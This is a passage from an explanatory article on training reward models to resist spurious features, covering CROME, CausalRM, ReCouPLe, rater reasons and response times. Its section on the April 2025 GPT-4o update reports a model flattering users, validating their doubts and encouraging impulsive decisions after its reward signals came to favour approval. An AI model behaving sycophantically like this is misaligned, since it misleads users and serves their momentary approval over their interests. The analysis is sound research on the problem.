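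Much of CROME's advantage on reWordBench also comes from its higher accuracy on the original benchmark. Among the joint models, accuracy fell from the original benchmark to the altered one by 19.8% for CROME, 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the ordinary model.

Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the rewriting cost about $120, compared with $300 for training a reward model. RRM's RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 82.5% when it was given 50% more ordinary data, while CROME reached 86.0% with two-thirds of its usual data.

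### Policies that still write long answers

A better test of a reward model is to train a policy with it. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B with three rounds of online DPO, using each reward model in turn to choose the best and worst of four responses. They evaluated the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also gives a length-controlled win rate, an estimate that corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses.

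| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length, ordinary = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 52.4% | 100 |
| ODIN | 38.5% | 41.5% | 52 |
| RRM | 79.6% | 56.2% | 106 |
| CROME | 78.5% | 59.9% | 96 |

CROME has the highest length-controlled win rate, but the policy trained with it writes responses only 4% shorter than the policy trained on the ordinary reward. ODIN halved the length, but its policy did worse on both measures. So a reward model can pass a test for length bias and still produce a long-winded policy. The pairs in which the better version is longer may be partly responsible, although some of the extra length may be useful.

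Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses. When each model picked from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, with the rest tied. On harmful requests, picking from more responses made attacks succeed more often with both models, though the increase was smaller with CROME. As the number of responses rose from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME.

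### What the tied pairs contribute

The researchers compared several ways of making tied pairs. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to RRM, in percentage points. Chat-Hard is the part of RewardBench with the most misleading pairs of chat responses.

| Tied pairs added to the rewrites | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question (the standard method) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
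| A response and its paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Better response, and the worse one rewritten to match its substance | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched substance | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

These figures don't support Srivastava and colleagues' claim that every kind of tied pair outperformed having none. The rewrites alone account for most of the gain. Pairs with an unrelated question help mainly on Chat-Hard, and they slightly reduce accuracy on the altered examples, where resistance to surface features should matter most.

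One possible reason is that a reward model can satisfy these ties and remain biased, by learning not to reward style only when a response is off topic. The researchers explain that, if a model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to reward them only in relevant responses. A policy normally writes relevant responses, so bullet points would still raise its reward. Matching the substance of two on-topic responses addresses the bias more directly, but only if the language model can make the substance equal, and the researchers found that it often did not.

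### A guarantee for ideal rewrites

The first version of the paper, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), contains a theorem about the rewritten pairs. Let k be the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of rewritten pairs. With high probability,

error in the weights ≤ 4√2 × R × ( 4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m) )

where R is the total size of the true weights, leaving out the few largest. The attractive part is the logarithm. Going from a hundred spurious attributes to ten thousand roughly doubles log(k + ℓ), so nobody needs to list them.

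The conditions are strict:

- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on causal attributes, singly or in pairs.
- Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.
- Each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and leaves everything else as it was.
- The program knows the exact difference in reward between the two versions, and among all the weights that fit, it picks those with the smallest total size.

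The finding that eight out of ten answers were longer already casts doubt on the third and fourth conditions, and the paper's discussion gives the example of length changing with clarity. The result depends on the last condition more than it seems to. In ideal pairs the spurious attributes don't vary, so the pairs contain no information about the weight of a spurious attribute on its own. The fitting rule sets that weight to zero because it prefers small weights. CROME fits a neural network without this rule, and its data include the original biased comparisons.

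The numbers don't fit CROME either. In the proof, R can leave out fewer than k/80 weights, which is none when k is 5. The bound is then at least 4.5 times the total size of the weights, so a reward model with every weight set to zero would satisfy it. The same is true for any k below 23. Constants in such proofs are often loose, so this isn't evidence against the method, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. The 2026 version of the paper leaves formal guarantees to future work.

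### CausalRM's two compartments

Yang and colleagues divide the reward model's internal representation and leave the comparisons unchanged. Their method, CausalRM, converts the list of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and response into two shorter lists, a "causal" one of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one of 512. The reward is a weighted sum of the causal numbers only.

Three further components are meant to sort information into the right part. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the two parts together, which discourages the model from throwing information away. A penalty on each part limits how much it can carry. An adversary tries to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to make the adversary fail. The model minimises

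error in predicting choices + 0.001 × (penalties on both parts + rebuilding error) − 0.05 × adversary's error

while the adversary learns to reduce its own error.

Unlike the guesser in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model, CausalRM's adversary works on the non-causal part, the numbers that the reward ignores. It pushes out of them any information that predicts the rater's choice, so the model can keep that information only in the causal part. This applies to length too, if length predicts the choice. In the bakery, fermentation time and crust colour predict the customers' choices equally well, and nothing in this loss identifies crust colour as the one to discard. The penalty may force the model to keep only one of the two, but it could keep crust colour.

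### Results on mathematics and dialogue

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two others, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM learns representations that help to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. InfoRM limits the information in the representation but does not divide it. For mathematics, the preference data paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For dialogue, the data came from HH-RLHF. In the table, "same" and "new" refer to test data from the training source and from other sources. The last column shows how well policies solved maths problems after reinforcement learning on each reward.

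| Reward model | Accuracy, maths (same / new) | Accuracy, dialogue (same / new) | Policy's correct maths answers (same / new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% / 83.0% | 70.6% / 59.7% | 67.8% / 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% / 82.2% | 71.1% / 60.7% | 72.5% / 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% / 82.5% | 70.8% / 59.8% | 48.0% / 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% / 85.6% | 72.3% / 62.3% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

Without reinforcement learning, the policy answered 66.9% and 80.0% correctly. CausalRM had the best result on every average, though it led GoalRM in correct answers by only 1.5 and 1.1 points. On dialogue prompts from the training source, another language model, Qwen3-Max, rated the CausalRM policy's response above the ordinary policy's in 55% of cases and below it in 12%.

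InfoRM is another case of reward misidentification. Its accuracy was within 2 points of the ordinary model's, but the policy trained with it increasingly wrote truncated solutions that lacked a final answer in the required format.

Yang and colleagues also tested two surface features. On maths, CausalRM's average reward for correct solutions barely changed with their length, and the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03. That figure depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on any bias, because a model whose scores all lie close together will appear insensitive to any feature.

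In the other test, which they call a test of sycophantic bias, they put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. So when only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of the preferred responses and 30% of the rejected ones. Average accuracy on the two halves of HH-RLHF fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model, 8.9 for GoalRM, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

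If the phrase appeared independently in the two test responses, only one response would contain it in 42% of pairs. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone, and the rest as well as before, would lose about 9 points, so the ordinary model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely. CausalRM's resistance is impressive, but its training loss doesn't obviously explain it, because the phrase was an excellent predictor of the training choices. The limit on information probably helped, since InfoRM also has one and lost far fewer points than the ordinary model. The phrase is also a poor stand-in for flattery, because it doesn't express agreement with anything the user has said. The researchers inserted it at random, so it certainly didn't cause anyone's preference.

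### Changing the data or changing the model

The two methods used different training data and benchmarks, so their gains are not directly comparable. They also differ in what they can achieve in principle, because CROME adds comparisons in which features that normally occur together vary separately, while CausalRM uses only the original comparisons. If two features always occur together in those comparisons, CausalRM can choose between them only by favoring simpler explanations, which will sometimes be right.

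However, CausalRM is easier to apply. It needs no second language model to define a good answer, and it cannot learn errors from bad rewrites. The methods could also be combined by training a divided reward model on rewritten pairs, which would provide information about which features belong in the causal part.

### Who decides what is spurious

CROME needs a list of the features that matter and treats all others as spurious, so it does not need a separate list of spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to identify the features that matter.

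Formatting shows why spurious attributes are hard to identify. The paper uses it as a standard example of one, yet Gemini reasonably included format in its list for the global-warming prompt, because the user had asked for a table. Asking about each prompt separately is a strength of the method. But the lists also depend on which model is asked. For a prompt requesting a 100-word article on learning JavaScript, Gemma-3-27B listed format, while Gemini listed relevance instead. Over 50 prompts, the two models' lists shared about 3.5 to 3.7 of their five attributes. Changing from Gemini to Gemma also lowered CROME's accuracy from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench.

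To test whether CROME merely copies Gemini, Srivastava and colleagues asked Gemini to judge RewardBench directly. Gemini scored 85.0%, and the reward model trained with its rewrites scored 87.9%. That is good evidence that the rewrites teach something beyond Gemini's direct judgements. On safety, though, the two scored almost the same (86.3% and 87.0%), about 9 points above the ordinary reward model. Safety was the category where CROME gained most, and there it may well have learned Gemini's view of which requests to refuse.

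RewardBench also contains judgements that are open to dispute. In one example, a user asks for help with a legal notice to a neighbour in a dispute over a shared fence. The benchmark counts a refusal as the correct response, so all three reward models were marked wrong for preferring a draft of the letter. Many people would prefer the draft too. A higher score on RewardBench means closer agreement with the people who built it, including on questions where reasonable people differ.

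### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The hardest cases are features that actually cause approval, such as flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

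OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, whose weights shape the models' behaviour. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

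For example, suppose the original reward scores an honest response 0.4 above a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.15. The honest response still leads by 0.25 after any one change, but all three together put the flattering response ahead by 0.05, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it describes this explanation as an early assessment.

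OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial had the same weakness as a held-out set of comparisons. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to win users' approval will tend to do well on measures of that approval, whether it is useful to users or just flatters them.

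### When flattery causes approval

Crust colour was spurious because customers didn't care about it, but users may actually like flattery. Suppose a developer gives users the same advice, randomly adds a line of praise for half of them, and finds that praise earns more thumbs-up. This experiment has overlap and no confounder, and the two versions differ in a single attribute. A positive weight on praise would therefore be correct in a reward model fitted to the results, and more data would only make the estimate more precise. The developer has no spurious feature to remove, and has to decide how much the language model should flatter users.

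Causal methods can identify what makes people approve of a response, but not whether a developer should want more of it. CausalRM would put flattery in its causal part, since flattery both predicts approval and causes it. With CROME, the outcome depends on what the language model lists as the attributes of a good response. If it listed "supportive tone", the rewritten pairs would train the reward model to value that tone, and a language model whose own training had rewarded flattery might well list it.

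The same counterfactual pair can therefore train three different rewards, depending on its label. Users might label the version with praise as better. A developer who wants the reward to ignore praise would label the pair a tie, and one who wants to discourage praise would prefer the plain version. Even after solving the technical problem of making the pair, a developer has to decide what the chatbot is for in order to choose the label. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the reward signals in the April update didn't reflect this.

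Some of the conflict is between what people like immediately and what they would endorse later. The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 29 April statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking people a week later whether the advice had helped might give a better signal, but this feedback would be slower and harder to collect, and some people would still be grateful for bad advice that flattered them.

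Discarding users' reactions altogether would have drawbacks too. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and developers who overrule their users can be wrong about what is good for those users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A developer could keep the thumbs-down as a warning and ignore the thumbs-up, though users may also click thumbs-down on an unwelcome truth.

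After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let testers' concerns block a release even when user trials look good. Counterfactual pairs could give an earlier warning. A developer could add praise or agreement to a few hundred responses, without changing the advice, and check whether the combined reward goes up. If it does, further training will probably produce more flattery, and the developer can change the reward weights before any user sees the result.

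## Asking raters for their reasons

CROME uses a language model to guess which attributes should decide a comparison, but a developer could also ask the rater. Suppose someone is teaching a robot arm to fetch a box big enough to store toys, and every comparison is between picking up a large red box and picking up a small blue one. The rater always prefers the large red box. A reward model that scores redness fits these choices perfectly, and will later prefer a small red box to a large blue one. A rater who adds "because the box is larger" tells the developer which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that trains the reward model on such reasons as well as on the choices.

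### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

The method has five steps:

1. A language model whose weights stay fixed turns the description of the task into a list of numbers, θ, and the rater's reason into another list of the same length, ψ.
2. A neural network, the trajectory encoder, turns each trajectory into a third list, φ. The reward is φ·θ, meaning that the program multiplies the matching numbers in φ and θ and adds up the results.
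3. The program projects φ onto the reason, which splits it into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

   reason part = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

   remainder = φ − reason part

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the reason part of the reward alone, so that this part has to explain the choice. A penalty equal to the squared gap between the two remainders holds everything else equal.

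Only the trajectory encoder learns. A further term stops the reason part from taking over the whole reward.

Suppose each list has two numbers, one for size and one for colour, and the task weights are (1, 1). The trajectory with the large red box is (2, 3) and the one with the small blue box is (1, 0), so their rewards are 5 and 1. An ordinary reward model would learn almost nothing more from this pair, because the gap of 4 already gives the rater's choice a probability of 98%.

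The reason "size" is the direction (1, 0), so projecting onto it keeps the first number and drops the second. The reason-aligned rewards are 2 and 1, a gap of 1, which gives the rater's choice a probability of only 73%, so training widens this gap. The remaining rewards are 3 and 0, a gap of 3, so the equality penalty is 9. Training reduces this penalty by making the encoder give both trajectories similar numbers for colour. If the encoder ends up with (4, 1) and (1, 1), colour no longer affects the choice.

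That is the strict variant. The looser one replaces the equality penalty with

− log σ(reason gap − remaining gap)

and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward. In the example, σ(1 − 3) is 0.12. This is also the probability that the reward model would give to the large box if the boxes swapped colours, since the colour gap would then count against it. The looser variant lets colour contribute to the reward as long as size outweighs it. Gaps of 5 for size and 2 for colour would add only 0.05 to its loss, but the strict variant would still impose a penalty of 4. Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict variant when a few recurring reasons explain nearly all the choices. The looser one suits raters who name one reason but also care about other things.

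### What connects the word to the feature

The worked example assumes that the first number measures size. In practice, the encoder starts with no connection between the direction for "larger" and size. If every comparison showed a large red box and a small blue one, the encoder could record redness in that direction and still satisfy every term of the loss, so ReCouPLe could not solve the toy-box problem from those comparisons alone.

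The program needs a second task in which the same reason goes with a different colour. If the rater also says "because the box is larger" after choosing a large blue box in another task, size is the simplest feature that explains both choices. The program learns from the shared reason that the two tasks depend on the same thing. The overlap still has to come from the data, but it can come from other tasks.

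### Swapped colours

In Hwang and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. The reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons per task when they received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, and from 500 when they received camera images. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested how often each model still preferred the right trajectory.

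One alternative used only the comparisons. Another, adapted from earlier work on feature questions, also trained the encoder to score the preferred trajectory higher in the direction of the reason, but did not hold the remainder equal. The table shows accuracy after the swap, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Numbers, 2 tasks | Numbers, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
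| Comparisons only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reason as an extra score | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

When trained only on comparisons, the model scored between 87% and 100% on every task with the original colours. After the colours were swapped, it did worse than chance with images and two tasks, which means it had mostly learned colour.

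The strict variant did best or tied for best in every column, but its lead varied from large to negligible. With four tasks and numerical inputs, it was only 1.4 points ahead of comparisons alone, and the looser variant did worse than comparisons alone. Four tasks with different colours probably supply much of the variety that the reasons were meant to substitute for. Holding the remainder equal matters more than the reason. Without the term that does this, the strict variant's accuracy with numerical inputs fell from 87% to 73% with two tasks and from 88% to 75% with four.

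The looser variant did better than the strict one when the reasons varied. In two tasks where the arm pushes a puck, the researchers tied the colour of the background to good behaviour and used four or five different reasons per task. After they swapped the backgrounds, the looser variant scored 79% and 90%, the strict variant scored 71% and 76%, and learning from comparisons alone scored 37% and 23%.

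### A task with no comparisons of its own

If reasons recur across tasks, a reward model might also work on a task that has no comparisons. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on three tasks with 2,000 comparisons each: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall. They then tested the models on lifting the puck with no wall. The difference between the two pushing tasks shows what the wall changes, so in principle a model can remove that effect from what it learned about lifting the puck past a wall.

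| Method | Push | Push past wall | Lift past wall | Lift, no wall (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Reason as an extra score | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

Accuracy on the new task improved by about 8 to 12 points, but a reward model with 66% accuracy is still poor. The test had only 100 comparisons per task, so each figure has a standard error of up to about 5 points. Both variants also lost accuracy on pushing past the wall. Even so, policies trained on the new task with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives.

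### Fewer reasons or more comparisons

Writing a reason for every comparison is tedious, so the researchers repeated the two-task experiment with reasons on only some pairs and the ordinary loss on the rest. After the colour swap, the strict variant scored 78.3% on picking and 94.0% on placing with reasons on 25% of the pairs, 76.7% and 94.7% with reasons on 50%, and 82.0% and 94.0% with reasons on all of them. A quarter of the reasons gave nearly all the benefit. The paper compares these results with a model trained on a single task, which scored 54.0% on picking, but a fairer baseline is the model that learned both tasks from comparisons alone, which scored 60.0%.

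They also varied the number of comparisons, with a reason for each one:

| Comparisons per task | Picking, comparisons only | Picking, strict | Placing, comparisons only | Placing, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

On the picking task, ReCouPLe, which uses raters' reasons, did better with 200 comparisons than the model without reasons did with 2,000. Between 200 and 2,000 comparisons, ReCouPLe gained 18 points and the model without reasons still gained 12, although Hwang and colleagues write that methods other than ReCouPLe quickly reach a ceiling.

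### Generated reasons and human ones

A program, rather than human raters, generated all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it attached "the cube is larger" to every comparison. In the puck tasks, it cited one component of the benchmark's reward formula, chosen with probability proportional to e raised to that component's contribution to the preferred trajectory's lead. If lifting contributed 2 and grip contributed 1, the program would cite lifting 73% of the time and grip 27%. It would occasionally cite a component on which the preferred trajectory was worse, so some reasons were wrong. But it always cited something that was part of the reward, and never the background.

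Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons from people. Their data consist of 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, in which human annotators also ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict the tags as well as the choices. The researchers also tried a penalty that has nothing to do with reasons and simply discourages rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next. They added each learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written one and trained a policy on the sum. Three people then judged pairs of trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with a weight of 0.2:

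| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal | Preferred by the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The reasons helped a great deal compared with using comparisons alone. The penalty helped more and required no extra work from the annotators, and adding reasons to it did not improve the judges' ratings. This suggests that a method using reasons should have to beat simple regularisation as well as plain comparisons. The result is not a direct test of ReCouPLe, because this method does not hold the remainder equal as ReCouPLe does, and the task had no deliberate spurious feature.

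### Questions about single features

Asking a rater to pick a feature from a list is simpler than interpreting a sentence. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred and which feature was most responsible, such as speed or distance to other cars. They assumed that

P(rater names feature f) ∝ exp( β × weight of f × size of the difference in f )

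where β measures how reliably people identify the right feature. Each answer then updates the probabilities of the possible weights, just as a choice does.

Ten people answered 20 questions of this kind and 20 ordinary comparisons. When they later chose between drives based on the two learned rewards, they picked the drive based on the richer questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's choices were also more consistent when the program asked about features, perhaps because it then selected pairs that differed in only a few of them. Simulations showed that raters should be free to answer "I don't know". But when the program tried to predict those answers while selecting questions, it learned much less, possibly in part because it used volume removal to select them.

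*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses what raters leave out. If a rater gives size as the reason for a choice, the program treats colour as irrelevant, swaps the colours and keeps the answer. For example, if the rater chose a large red box over a small blue one, the program adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. This supplies the comparison missing from the toy-box example without anyone having to build the boxes. If one feature out of six matters and the other five differ between the options, a single answer yields 31 additional comparisons.

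In their study, 36 people in three groups of 12 compared mushrooms that had six features, such as colour and smell. One group answered questions about each feature and also described what mattered, and it produced the most accurate rewards, especially when only one feature counted. However, the researchers had given participants the reward function and trained them to apply it, so they did not have to work out their own reasons. The method also requires features that a program can swap, which Peng and colleagues point out is hard with text. CROME's rewrites had the same difficulty.

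Naming a feature can also distract people from the others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants demonstrated a task after learning which feature the robot did not understand. They concentrated on that feature and took less care with the others. Raters comparing options might also pay less attention to other features if a robot keeps asking about the laptop.

### How long the rater took

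Response times require no extra effort from the rater. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap r. With thresholds at ½ and −½,

P(better option chosen) = σ(r)

average time = tanh(r/2) / (2r)

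where tanh is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 as r grows. The first line is the Bradley-Terry model, so the drift-diffusion model keeps the usual assumption about choices and adds a prediction about time.

Response times add the most information when one option is much better than the other, because raters then almost always choose the better one. At a gap of 6, a rater picks the worse option about once in 400 comparisons, and at a gap of 8 about once in 3,000. Distinguishing the two gaps by choices alone would take thousands of answers, but the average response time is a quarter shorter at the larger gap, 0.062 instead of 0.083. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, for a linear reward, the error grows exponentially with the size of the reward when the program learns from choices alone, and far more slowly when it also uses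 response times.

Response times can also show how strongly each rater feels, which choices alone cannot. Under the drift-diffusion model, raters with stronger preferences answer faster. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of anonymous raters, even if each rater answers only once.

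They tested this on 13,793 real decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous decisions, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the target (an error of about 3.6 degrees), while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5 degrees). This is the best result so far with real response times, but the reward had only two features, and the proof assumes that all raters are equally cautious.

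Response times look less promising for chatbot data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices by speed and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. With simulated times, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance using 61% to 83% of the data. It did not help with the recorded times in MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. The researchers suspect that these times were uninformative because raters also had to record how strong their preference was and justify it. A developer who wants both reasons and response times should therefore stop timing before asking for the reason. Even then, raters spend much of the time reading, and long responses take longer to read however clear the preference is.

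Ranking comparisons by agreement among each pair's four raters worked better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs, but it requires several people to judge every pair.

### Whether people know their reasons

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of these trials. One participant had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Wu also cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred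 the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position.

People can evidently give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, so the fluency of an explanation is weak evidence that it is true. Their accuracy about choices they did make has to be measured separately. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the importance people said they gave each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found a weaker link when parents chose between schools, with an average correlation of 0.39. Applying the parents' stated weights would have changed 16% of their choices. In both cases people were judging options by known attributes, which is probably easier than explaining why one paragraph reads better than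 another.

A false reason can be worse than no reason. If the rater in the worked example wanted the large box but said "because it is red", the reason-aligned gap would be 3 and the remaining gap 1. The strict variant would then train the reward to depend more on colour and not on size. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy, but their experiments do not include mistakes of this kind. A sensible test would give a known share of comparisons a reason that names the spurious feature, and measure how quickly the advantage of using reasons disappears as that share grows.

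Raters' choices may be unreliable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Asking for a reason cannot make a comparison reliable if the rater had no real preference.

### What a reason costs

A choice among eight equally likely features provides up to three bits, while a comparison provides at most one, but making the choice takes the rater time. In the mushroom study, people who answered a separate question about each feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration. Since that group had the most to do, the difference between the groups may well be chance.

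If a comparison takes 5 seconds and a typed reason takes another 15, a thousand comparisons with reasons on a quarter of them would take about 2.4 hours, and 2,000 comparisons without reasons would take about 2.8. In the two-task cube experiment, the thousand comparisons with some reasons gave 78% on picking and 94% on placing, while the 2,000 without reasons gave 69% and 77%. On these figures, reasons are worth the time if people's reasons are as good as the generated ones. If a developer already suspects colour, showing raters a few large blue boxes takes even less time. Reasons are more valuable when nobody has noticed the spurious feature, because the rater only has to name what mattered.

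### Reasons with more than one part

ReCouPLe turns each reason into a single direction, however long the sentence is. Because the trajectory encoder is a neural network, it can record something as complicated as closeness to a moderate speed along one direction. A reason such as "it was quick, but it slowed down near the laptop" is harder to represent because it names two features and a condition, and one direction cannot show how much of one feature the rater would give up for the other.

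Hwang and colleagues tested different wordings by replacing "the cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases for each task, including "smaller cube is not picked". The strict variant's accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on exact phrasing, but every paraphrase expressed the same simple reason. In the mushroom study, a rater could name several features at once, and the program would keep them all fixed while swapping the rest. This handles a two-part reason only if both parts are on the list of features.
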